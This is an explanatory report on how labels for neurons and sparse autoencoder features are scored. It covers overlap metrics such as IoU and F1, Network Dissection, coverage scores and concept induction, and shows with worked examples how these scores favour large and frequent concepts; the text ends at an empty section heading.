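# How labels for individual neurons are scored, and how the scores favour large and frequent concepts

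## What a neuron label is and how it is scored

A neuron label is a short description, such as "dog" or "water or river", of what makes one part of a neural network respond. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, tuned by training to do some task well. A neuron is a place in that chain that produces a number, called its activation, which changes with the input. In a network that processes images, a neuron of the common convolutional kind gives one number for each location in the image, so its activations form a coarse map. In a language model, a neuron gives one number for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Nobody assigns meanings to neurons in advance, so researchers have to find out what a neuron responds to by running inputs through the network and looking at its activations.

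A neuron's activity sometimes matches a single familiar concept. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "ski resort" and "hangar". Its training data contained no label for airplanes, but one neuron, unit 150, was most active on the parts of images that showed airplanes, so they labelled it "airplane".

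Researchers in this field use the word "neuron" loosely. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as anything that turns a network's input into a single number. This includes the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses one layer's activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers score labels for these features the same way as labels for ordinary neurons, and "neuron" below refers to both.

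*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) lists safety assessment, bias detection and model editing as uses for neuron labels. All of these depend on the label being right. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) describes a hypothetical chest X-ray model with a neuron labelled "lung opacity" that actually responds to one hospital's markings on its images. A doctor who believed the label would trust the model's diagnosis for a bad reason.

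There are too many labels for people to check each one by eye. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) came with machine-written explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, which was already an old and small model. A single sparse autoencoder typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), while studies that rely on manual inspection usually cover about a hundred. Software therefore proposes the labels, and a numerical score replaces human judgement of whether each label fits.

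### What goes into a score

To score candidate labels for a neuron, a researcher records the neuron's activations on a set of inputs, called the probing dataset. Each candidate also needs annotations that mark where its concept occurs in the dataset. The annotations can come from people or from another model. A similarity metric then compares the activations with each candidate's annotations and gives the candidate a single score. Oikarinen and colleagues found that 19 published evaluation methods, covering both vision and language models, fit this scheme. The methods differ in their metric, dataset and source of annotations, and in whether they compare activations with annotations per input, per pixel or per token.

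The candidate with the highest score becomes the label. Bau and colleagues scored each neuron against 1,825 candidates, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. They used a separate image model to mark the pixels that belonged to each candidate. The procedure is based on Network Dissection, a pixel-matching method from 2017. For unit 150, "airplane" scored highest, with an overlap score of only 9.0%. A weakness of choosing the highest-scoring candidate is that every neuron gets a label, even when all the candidates fit badly. Bau and colleagues therefore left neurons whose best score was under 4% out of their count of matched concepts.

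Scores of this kind test a label against what activates a neuron, not against the neuron's effect on the network's output, and the two can differ. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on sentences about business and finance but, when amplified, pushes the model's text towards the topic of war.

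### Masks and counts

Activations are continuous, but many metrics need binary values. The usual solution is to set a threshold, and the inputs, pixels or tokens with activations above it make up the neuron mask. Bau and colleagues set the threshold so that the top 1% of a neuron's activations, over all images and positions, count as active. Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero. The choice matters because a top-1% rule gives every neuron a mask of the same size, whether the thing it responds to is rare or common.

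A label's concept mask is the set of inputs, pixels or tokens on which the annotations mark the concept as present. When an annotation is a fraction, such as the share of human raters who saw a dog, Oikarinen and colleagues round it, so half or more counts as present.

With both masks in hand, every item in the dataset falls into one of four cells.

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
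| **Neuron active** | both | neuron only |
| **Neuron inactive** | concept only | neither |

Four common metrics follow from the counts in these cells:

- Recall = both / (both + neuron only)
- Precision = both / (both + concept only)
- Intersection over union (IoU) = both / (both + neuron only + concept only)
- F1 = 2 × both / (2 × both + neuron only + concept only)

Recall is the share of the neuron mask on which the concept is present. It falls when the neuron responds to things the label leaves out. Precision is the share of the concept mask on which the neuron is active. It falls when the label covers things that leave the neuron inactive. IoU divides the overlap of the two masks by the area that either mask covers, so both kinds of error lower it. It satisfies 1/IoU = 1/recall + 1/precision − 1, so it can never be higher than the lower of precision and recall. F1 is the harmonic mean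 of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either of them is low. None of the four formulas includes the "neither" cell. For a rare concept, that cell holds nearly the whole dataset, so a metric that counted it as agreement would give almost any label a high score.

IoU and F1 are really one metric on two scales. Write U for the number of items that at least one mask covers, so that IoU = both / U. The denominator of F1 is then U + both. Dividing the top and bottom of the F1 formula by U gives

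F1 = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU).

This expression rises steadily from 0 to 1 as IoU does, so F1 and IoU always rank candidate labels in the same order. But their values differ. The 9.0% IoU of unit 150 corresponds to an F1 of about 16.5%, so labels scored by F1 in one paper will look better than they should next to labels scored by IoU in another, unless the reader converts the scores.

### A neuron for pets

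Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the metrics with a dataset of six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron is active only on the first three. The correct label is "pet". The table gives the counts and scores for four candidate labels, with F1 calculated from the formula above.

| Candidate | Both | Neuron only | Concept only | Neither | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 |
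|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| cat | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| pet | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

"Animal" gets perfect recall because everything that activates the neuron is an animal. Recall depends only on the images inside the neuron mask, so the bear, the monkey and the flamingo don't affect it. A researcher who used recall alone would have no reason to prefer "pet" to "animal", or even to "thing". Precision has the opposite problem, because "dog" and "cat" both score 1 even though each leaves out part of what the neuron responds to. Only "pet" scores 1 on either IoU or F1. Oikarinen and colleagues then turned this pattern into general tests of metrics.

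The example favours IoU in one respect, because the right label, "pet", is on the list. Without it, "dog" would win with 0.67, ahead of "animal" with 0.50, and the researcher could not tell from the winning score that a better word existed.

### Two meanings of "precision"

Precision and recall can mean different things in different papers on neuron labels. The terms come from the study of classifiers, in which one thing predicts another, and the papers differ on which is the predictor. In some, the label predicts the neuron, so the neuron should be active if the image contains a dog. In others, the neuron predicts the concept, so the image should contain a dog if the neuron is active. The "both" cell means the same thing either way, but the two kinds of error swap places, and so do precision and recall.

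Huang and colleagues, like Oikarinen and colleagues, use the label to predict when the neuron activates. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used "precision" for what is called recall under that convention. They showed crowd workers the 60 images that most strongly activated a neuron, and asked them to name the common theme and mark the images that did not fit it. The neuron's "precision" was the share of images that did fit. If 50 of the 60 images showed lamps, as in the example from *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), it would be 50/60, or 0.83. This score does not measure how many other lamps fail to activate the neuron.

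Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, also treat neurons as detectors, in their case of properties of text such as its language. They read high precision with low recall as a sign that the neuron may represent something narrower than the concept under test, such as French nouns when the concept is French. Under the opposite convention, that neuron has high recall and low precision for the label "French", which is too broad for it. The same three people wrote *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* and the later 2025 paper by Yan and colleagues, but the two papers define precision and recall in opposite ways.

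From here on, this report treats the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity. Recall is the share of the neuron mask on which the concept is present, and precision is the share of the concept mask on which the neuron is active. The report keeps these definitions even when a paper it discusses uses other terms. The safest way to check a paper's usage is to look at the denominator of each score. IoU and F1 are the same whichever mask is treated as the prediction, because they treat the two masks alike.

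### Choosing a label and checking it

Researchers use scores to choose a label, by scoring many candidates and keeping the best. They also use scores to evaluate how well a label that has already been chosen, or that a language model has written, describes the neuron. The same metric can be used for both tasks, but the data should be different. Any score measured on a finite dataset depends partly on chance, so the highest of a thousand scores will tend to overstate how well its label would do on new inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating a label on data that doesn't overlap with the data used to produce it.

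Yan and colleagues estimate how far a label's measured score can be from its true score. They point out that ordinary machine learning searches for a network that matches a human concept, while labelling searches for a human concept that matches part of a network, so standard results about overfitting still apply. For a single label fixed in advance, their bound on the gap between the two scores is √(ln(2/δ) / 2n), where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails and n is the number of independent examples that count towards the metric. For IoU, those are the examples in at least one of the two masks. Dividing δ by the number of candidate labels makes the bound cover all of them at once.

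Suppose that 600 examples count and δ is 5%. One label fixed in advance gives a margin of about 0.055, and a list of 1,000 candidates with masks of that size raises it to about 0.094. These are worst cases, and typical errors should be smaller. The formula suggests that a long list is a smaller problem than a shortage of examples. The list's length enters only through a logarithm, while a concept and a neuron that are both rare can leave very few examples to count.

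Careful studies now normally test a label on data that was not used to choose it, though the arrangements vary. Bau and colleagues took unit 150, already labelled "airplane" on scene photographs, and tested it on ImageNet, whose images and categories do not overlap with the network's training set. A simple threshold on the neuron's peak activation distinguished airliners and warplanes from everything else with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. This supports the label much more strongly than the 9.0% IoU does, although the test was easier, since the neuron had to respond to the right images but did not have to trace the airplane's outline. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) likewise takes the top-scoring candidate as the label and then measures its quality on held-out test sets. For language models, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes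 two separate sets of articles, of about 500,000 tokens each, one for writing descriptions and one for testing them. One language model writes the descriptions and another tests them.

Huang and colleagues took 300 GPT-2 neuron labels from the top of the range, all with scores of at least 0.8 on OpenAI's own measure, and tested them on new sentences. The mean F1 was 0.56. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, so on average half of what activated the neurons fell outside the label. Overfitting may not be the main reason for the lower scores, since OpenAI's measure was a different metric and used only ten text excerpts per neuron.

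## Pixel overlap and Network Dissection

Most overlap scores for neurons go back to one method. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) treated each channel of a convolutional network as a crude segmentation program, one that marks the pixels of an image where some concept appears. They graded every channel on 1,197 segmentation tasks, one for each concept in Broden, an image collection they assembled from existing labelled datasets. Nobody had trained the channels for any of these tasks. They wanted to find out whether a channel's strongest responses fell on the pixels of something people have a word for.

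### From activation map to label

The method requires no training. The researchers pass each of Broden's more than 60,000 images through the network once and record every channel's activation map. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a common image network, each map is a 14 × 14 grid.

They then give each channel its own threshold, set so that 0.5% of its activations exceed it, counting every grid location in every image. On a 14 × 14 grid, this averages about one active location per image, but the active locations cluster in certain images. A channel for airplanes could have dozens in a photograph of an airport and none in the next hundred photographs. In the longer journal version of the paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) explain that they chose a strict threshold to bring out specific concepts, since a looser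 one tends to produce general labels such as colours.

The grid is much coarser than the photograph, so the next step enlarges it to the resolution of the concept masks. Each grid value sits at the centre of its receptive field, the part of the image that can affect it, and bilinear interpolation fills the gaps with weighted averages of the neighbouring values. The neuron mask contains every pixel whose interpolated activation reaches the threshold. Its regions are smooth blobs that can overlap an airplane but can't follow the edges of its wings.

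The method then compares the neuron mask with the mask of each concept. If M(x) is the neuron mask on image x and L(x) is the concept mask, the score is

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|,

where the bars count pixels and both sums run over images. Broden's source datasets label different kinds of things, so the sums for a concept include only images with at least one label of the same category, such as material or object part. Without this rule, a channel for wood would score worse for every wooden table in a dataset whose makers never labelled materials.

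The concept with the highest IoU becomes the label, and Bau and colleagues call the channel a detector for that concept if the IoU is above 0.04. A channel can pass 0.04 for several concepts, but only the top one counts. To summarise a layer, they count its "unique detectors", the number of different concepts that its detectors match, so ten dog detectors add only one to the total.

### Why images with large masks weigh most

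The formula sums the intersections and the unions over the whole dataset before dividing, so each image counts in proportion to the number of pixels in its union. Computing an IoU for each image and averaging the results would instead give every image the same weight.

The two can disagree badly. Suppose ten images contain cars. In one, a close-up, the car fills 100,000 pixels, and in each of the other nine a distant car fills 1,000. Neuron A is active on 60,000 pixels of the close-up car and nowhere else. Neuron B is active on exactly the pixels of the nine distant cars.

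| | Shared pixels, all images | Union, all images | Dataset-wide IoU | Average of per-image IoUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 60,000 | 109,000 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Neuron B | 9,000 | 109,000 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

*Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (Wang, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of sizes this unequal from a dataset of street scenes, where the front wheel of one car covers around 600,000 pixels and the whole of another car covers around 1,000. The paper studies models built for segmentation and attributes a bias towards large objects to the summing. However, Wang and colleagues trained 15 models, and the two kinds of average ranked them in nearly the same order. This result is only mildly reassuring about neurons, because a single neuron can be inactive on many of the images that contain its concept.

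For concepts such as "dog" and "train", Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, picked the neuron with the highest summed IoU and then computed its IoU on each image separately. The IoU was 0 on many images, often because no activation reached the 0.5% threshold. Missed dogs lower the summed score, since their pixels count toward the union. But a neuron that is active on part of every dog can still get the same summed score as one that is active on a few large dogs and none of the others.

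Averaging also requires a rule for images that don't contain the concept. In their main benchmark, Wang and colleagues leave such images out of a class's average, even when the model wrongly marks the class there. Doing the same for a neuron label would discard much of the evidence against the label. The summed score in *Net2Vec* also leaves these images out. Network Dissection's sums include those that have labels of the same category as the concept, so a neuron labelled "dog" scores lower if it is active on photographs of sheep.

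### The check against human labels

AlexNet is an early image network with five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5. Bau and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge the labels for neurons in a version trained to recognise scenes. For comparison, the researchers used phrases that people had written for the same neurons in the 2014 study by Zhou, Khosla and colleagues. Workers first confirmed which of those phrases were valid, which left 194 of the 256 neurons in conv5 and 57 of the 96 in conv1.

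For each remaining neuron, workers saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted, along with either the human phrase or the Network Dissection label. They voted on whether the description fit most of the regions, without knowing its source.

| Share of labels that workers accepted | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
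| From Network Dissection | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The gap is widest in conv1, where colours and textures dominate and Broden had too few suitable words. Even in conv5, the results depended on the type of concept. Zhou and colleagues report that workers accepted 75% of the automatic labels for object neurons but only 39% for texture neurons. They accepted 96% of the human phrases for textures. Some mismatches were more differences of description than errors. For one neuron, the method produced "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

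The 71% covers only neurons that people had already named, so it probably overstates the share of good labels in the whole layer. The workers also saw only the images with the strongest activations, so their votes, like recall, could not show that a label was too broad. The check supports the labels as descriptions of a neuron's strongest responses, a weaker claim than the one IoU tests.

### The rotation test

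With 1,197 concepts to choose from, almost any pattern of activity might match one well enough to pass 0.04. To test this, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 channels of AlexNet's conv5 with 256 random mixtures of those channels. They made the mixtures by multiplying the activations at each location by a random orthogonal matrix Q, which acts as a rotation. The rotation loses no information, because multiplying by the transpose of Q restores the original activations. If interpretable concepts lay in every direction, the mixtures should match about as many concepts as the original channels did.

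The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors, and partial rotations caused smaller losses that grew with the size of the rotation. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of unique detectors fell in both. They also retrained the layers above the rotation to see whether the network could still use the mixtures. Accuracy on scenes rose from 50.3% to 51.7%, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without the rotation.

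This is the best evidence that a label from Network Dissection reflects something particular about the neuron. It also shows that the 0.04 cut-off is high enough to exclude some mixtures. The size of the drop needs some care to interpret, because the number of unique detectors is a count of different concepts, which would also fall if many mixtures passed the cut-off but shared a few labels. Some mixtures still passed, so a score above 0.04 doesn't by itself establish that a neuron is special.

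In the same experiment, IoU gave information that the top images did not. One of the mixtures appeared from its top images to be a consistent detector of heads, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single neuron for heads.

### What an IoU of 0.04 or 0.1 means

An IoU is easiest to interpret when the two masks are the same size. Precision, recall and F1 are then equal, so converting the IoU to F1 gives the fraction of each mask that overlaps the other. Any active pixel outside the concept mask is a false positive.

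| IoU | Share of the neuron mask on the concept | False positives per correct pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 7.7% | 12 |
| 0.10 | 18.2% | 4.5 |
| 0.25 | 40.0% | 1.5 |
| 0.30 | 46.2% | 1.2 |
| 0.33 | 50.0% | 1 |

At the cut-off, 12 of every 13 active pixels lie outside the concept, and the neuron is inactive on 12 of every 13 of the concept's pixels. At 0.1, both proportions are 9 of every 11. These matches are poor but better than chance. Two unrelated masks that each cover 0.5% of the dataset would share about 0.5% of their pixels, so the 7.7% (1 in 13) shared at the cut-off is roughly 15 times the chance level.

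A neuron can have a low IoU without many false positives if its mask is much smaller than the concept's. If a concept covers 25 times as many pixels as the neuron mask, a neuron that is active only on that concept scores just 0.04. The coarse grid also lowers scores. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the weaker results of GoogLeNet, another image network, to the 7 × 7 grid of its last layer. An earlier GoogLeNet layer with a 14 × 14 grid did better than VGG-16. The vocabulary can lower scores too. Zhou and colleagues note that a neuron for the legs of wooden stools would get a low IoU with "chair".

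An IoU of 1 is also an unrealistic standard. One of the models that Wang and colleagues trained specifically for segmentation averaged 0.46 on ADE20K, a dataset of labelled scenes closely related to one of Broden's sources.

### The dispute over the cut-off

Bau and colleagues give no derivation for 0.04. They defend it by arguing that moving the cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. In the journal version, the ranking from most unique detectors to fewest is ResNet, DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This defence is reasonable for comparing networks, which was their main use of the method, but it doesn't help someone judge whether a particular neuron deserves its label.

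In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, a philosopher's review of the evidence, Freiesleben (2023) calls the IoU cut-off of 0.04 "surprisingly low" and objects that it is unexplained. He points out that even the best example neurons reach an IoU of only about 0.30. In ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of neurons pass the cut-off. About three quarters of the concepts match no neuron, while up to 37 neurons share the label "airplane".

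He overstates the problem when he says an IoU of 0.04 means highlighting the same regions "in 4% of cases". IoU is not a share of cases, and if the two masks are the same size, an IoU of 0.04 means that nearly 8% of each mask overlaps the other. His main point still holds, because even at an IoU of 0.30, more than half of the active pixels fall outside the concept when the masks are the same size.

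Freiesleben also argues that a neuron represents a concept only if removing the neuron damages the network's use of that concept, and he considers the reported effects small. In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues found larger effects by removing neurons in groups. When they removed the 20 neurons, out of 512, that mattered most for recognising a given type of scene, accuracy on that type fell to an average of 53.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. Neurons important for many types of scene also tended to have higher IoUs, so overlap has some connection with what the network uses. However, they chose the 20 neurons by their importance, not by their labels.

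Neurons with high scores can still fail a test of whether they detect whole objects. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* examines the neurons with the highest Network Dissection scores (IoU) for "bus" in three networks. Buses made up less than 75% of the 60 ImageNet images that activated each neuron most, so none of the neurons met the 2014 study's standard for an object detector. The test is somewhat harsh, because each ImageNet image has only one class, and a bus in the background of a photograph from another class counts as a miss.

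This result seems to conflict with the 85.6% balanced accuracy of unit 150, the airplane neuron. Much of the conflict arises because airplanes are rare. Balanced accuracy gives airplanes and everything else equal weight, but airplanes make up only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If the neuron's error rate were 14.4% on both groups and all classes were equally common, about 84 images of other things would pass its threshold for every airplane image that did. The neuron carries a good deal of information about airplanes, but "airplane" would still be a poor guess for an image that activated it.

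### What researchers still use

*GAN Dissection* (2018) applied the overlap score to networks that generate images. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues changed the activation threshold and the source of the concept masks but kept the cut-off.

Some recent work still uses much of the original method. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) takes the top 0.5% of activations, enlarges the maps, computes a dataset-wide IoU and uses Broden as one of its datasets. It also keeps the 2017 cut-off, treating neurons below 0.04 as not interpretable. Its labels are short logical formulas instead of single concepts, and its search is guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU among those it allows. The scores are still low, although formulas are more flexible than single concepts. Among neurons for which this search and the usual faster one gave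 different formulas, the best formulas averaged 0.077 in a ResNet, 0.049 in AlexNet and 0.041, barely above the cut-off, in a DenseNet. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) also keeps the summed IoU, but compares human annotations with masks from several segmentation models.

In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) use Network Dissection to label directions. These are weighted mixtures of channels, like those in the rotation test, but selected by training. They call this a best-effort approach because the available annotations may not cover what an unsupervised method finds. Other projects use only the Broden dataset. *Probing the Probes* (2025) draws 148 object concepts and their masks from it, and *CE-FAM* (2025) evaluates concept regions on it.

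*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) searches in the opposite direction, from concept to feature. For each class of object in ADE20K, it picks the sparse autoencoder feature that best matches the human-drawn masks, as measured by F1. It then divides that F1 by the F1 of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise the same class from the network's activations. Unlike the 0.04 cut-off, this ratio has a reference point, since a score of 1 means that a single feature does as well as the probe.

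## Coverage scores and what each one counts

IoU combines two kinds of error, so a researcher can't tell from a low IoU whether a label is too broad or too narrow. Many papers therefore also report other scores, several of which are called "coverage". Depending on the paper, coverage can be recall, a count of images, or the accuracy of a yes-or-no prediction. The term is also used in software testing, where it has nothing to do with labels. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) defines neuron coverage as the share of a network's neurons that a set of test inputs activates above a threshold.

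### Four scores from the same two masks

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, give formulas for four scores of this kind. They divide each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and find a separate label for each range. The neuron mask M(x) contains the pixels of image x whose activation falls in the chosen range, and L(x) is the concept mask as before. The formulas also work with a single threshold.

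- Activation coverage = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x)|
- Detection accuracy = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |L(x)|
- Sample coverage = images where M(x) and L(x) share a pixel / images where L(x) has a pixel
- Explanation coverage = images where M(x) and L(x) share a pixel / images where M(x) has a pixel

Activation coverage is recall and detection accuracy is precision, both measured in pixels. Sample coverage and explanation coverage count images, and an image counts towards the numerator if the neuron's activation and the concept share even one pixel. Sample coverage divides by the number of images that contain the concept, so it is a loose, image-level version of precision. Explanation coverage is the corresponding version of recall.

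A small example shows how far apart the four can be. Suppose that five images have 100 pixels each and the label is "boat".

| Image | Boat pixels | Active pixels | Shared pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 20 | 15 |

Activation coverage is 15/20, or 0.75, and detection accuracy is 15/60, or 0.25. The masks share at least one pixel in two images. Three images contain a boat, so sample coverage is 2/3, and four contain active pixels, so explanation coverage is 2/4. Images 1 and 2 count equally towards sample coverage and explanation coverage, although only one boat pixel in image 2 is active.

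Three other labels fit the same neuron worse. "Anything" covers all 500 pixels. "Harbour", a scene label, covers all of images 1 and 2. "Flag" covers only 4 pixels of the boat in image 1, all of them active.

| Label | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy | Sample coverage | Explanation coverage | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boat | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| anything | 1 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.04 |
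| harbour | 0.80 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| flag | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

On each of the four scores, some other label scores higher than "boat". Activation coverage and detection accuracy have the same flaws that recall and precision had for the pet neuron, so "anything" scores highest on the first and "flag" on the second. "Anything" also gets full explanation coverage, though a much smaller label could do the same with one well-placed pixel in each of images 1, 2, 4 and 5. Large concepts and rare ones can both score well on sample coverage. "Harbour" fills its images, so an active pixel anywhere in them counts as a match, while "flag" occurs in only one image and happens to match there.

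"Boat" has the highest IoU, but only by a small margin. La Rosa and colleagues recommend reading all the scores together because each has a weakness when used alone.

The formulas are more reliable than the descriptions in words. La Rosa and colleagues write that an explanation coverage near 1 means the neuron fires when the input includes the label. By their formula, it means the reverse, that the label is present and overlaps the active region when the neuron fires. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), a thesis that uses the same metrics, describes sample coverage and explanation coverage in identical words. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* reuses all four scores, so the names are likely to remain in use.

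### High coverage from uninformative labels

La Rosa and colleagues computed the scores for the last layer of ResNet18, an image network, using ADE20K's annotations. The first row below shows averages for the single-concept labels that Network Dissection chose from the top 0.5% of activations. The other two rows show averages for labels of up to three concepts, fitted to the strongest and weakest of the five ranges.

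| Activations | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy | Sample coverage | Explanation coverage | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Strongest range | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Weakest range | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.27 |

In the first row, sample coverage (0.58) is almost four times detection accuracy (0.15). Most of those labels were scenes, which cover the whole image, so the neuron only had to be active somewhere in the picture. Reporting only sample coverage would make these labels look much better than reporting only detection accuracy.

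The weakest activations have the best scores in every column, including IoU. However, their labels tended to be unions of colours such as "black or blue or grey", and the same few labels recurred across neurons. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, every range received labels of this type. They call these default labels, meaning labels the search returns when activations are random. In the trained ResNet18, they found default labels for 93% of the weakest ranges and none of the strongest, so an explanation coverage of 0.99 was a sign that the label had failed.

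### Concept induction

A research group centred on Kansas State University uses "coverage" in a different sense. Its method, concept induction, starts from a set P of images that activate a neuron and a set N of images that do not. Software then searches an ontology, a formal catalogue of concepts and the relations between them, for an expression that fits the images in P but not those in N. If the ontology lists skyscrapers as a type of building, the software can deduce that an image annotated with "skyscraper" also fits the expression "building".

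Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, applied the method to a network they had trained to sort ADE20K photographs into ten scene types. They studied a layer of 64 neurons near the end of the network, where each neuron outputs one number per image. The concept annotations listed the objects in each image but not their positions. The researchers matched the object names to a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia. Some of the resulting labels joined two classes, such as "footboard, chain", which fits only images that contain both.

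Dalal and colleagues passed 1,370 images through the network and found each neuron's maximum activation. P contains the images that reach at least 80% of that maximum, and N contains those at or below 20%, including images with no activation at all. Images in between are excluded. Because the thresholds depend on the maximum, one unusually high activation can reduce P to a handful of images.

The search ranks expressions by this score:

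coverage = (images in P that fit + images in N that do not fit) / (all images in P and N).

This is ordinary classification accuracy, with the expression as the classifier. Unlike activation coverage, it counts images as correct when the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent. It also leaves out images with intermediate activations, which are probably the hardest to classify.

Suppose P has 50 images and N has 950. The table gives the coverage, recall and precision of three bad labels on these 1,000 images.

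| Label | Fits in P | Fits in N | Recall | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True of no image | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.95 |
| Too narrow | 10 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Too broad | 50 | 50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The empty label, which is true of no image, scores 0.95 because it is right about every image in N. In general, its score equals N's share of the images, which is a well-known problem with using accuracy for rare concepts. If P and N were the same size, the empty label would score 0.50, so a coverage of 0.95 would mean much more.

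Dalal and colleagues don't report the sizes of P and N, but N was evidently much larger. When they used GPT-4 to propose labels for a comparison, they cut N to one image per scene type because the full set was too long for the prompt, but kept all of P because it was small.

### Confirmation with new images

Coverage only selects the candidate label. To test the label, Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for it and ran the images they found through the network. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of these target images activated the neuron. The neuron labelled "crosswalk" was activated by 165 of its 186 target images (88.7%). Images found with the other neurons' labels activated it 28.9% of the time.

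Of the 50 neurons that responded to any image, 20 had confirmed labels. Coverage barely predicted which labels were confirmed. It ranged from 0.961 to 1.000 across all 50 neurons and averaged 0.993 for the confirmed labels and 0.992 for the rest. The label "paper towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999, yet none of its 87 target images activated the neuron.

The confirmation rule is a much better test than coverage, but it measures only how often the neuron is active when the concept is present. Dalal and colleagues state that they ignore how often the neuron responds to other images, so a neuron that was active on every image would pass with any label.

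The definition of "active" makes this gap wider. Their tables describe an active neuron as one above 80% of its maximum activation. But the percentages match, to three decimal places, those the group later published for any activation above zero, so even a faint response seems to have counted as active. For one "skyscraper" neuron, for example, both papers give 99.359% for target images and 54.893% for the others.

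### The "snowy mountain" neuron

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with a different network and a different dataset, SUN2012. They examined 64 neurons and confirmed labels for 32. For 29 of these, activations on separate images were also significantly stronger for target images than for others under a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the activations and checks whether one group tends to rank higher.

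Neuron 0 had the confirmed label "snowy mountain", with a coverage of 0.986. The neuron was activated by 95% of target images and by about 53% of the images found with other labels. Some of those other images may also have shown snowy mountains, since another neuron had the label "snow, mountain". But most of the other labels were for things like toilets, dishwashers and crosswalks.

These rates make the neuron a weak detector. If one photograph in ten showed a snowy mountain, only about one in six of the photographs that activated the neuron would show one.

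The strength of the neuron's response does carry information. In the separate test images, the median activation was 5.99 for snowy mountains and 0.23 for everything else. More than half of the other images counted as active despite that low median, so "active" again seems to have meant anything above zero. A higher threshold would probably have removed many of the false alarms.

Two other neurons show how the 80% rule can rank a worse label above a better one. "Fence" passed easily because 98.75% of target images activated its neuron, but so did 77.85% of other images. "Crosswalk" barely passed, with 81.25% of target images and 23.42% of others. Target images were therefore about 3.5 times as likely as other images to activate the "crosswalk" neuron, but only 1.3 times as likely to activate the "fence" neuron. Both labels also passed the Mann–Whitney test, which can detect a consistent difference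 even when the two groups overlap heavily.

### Error margins

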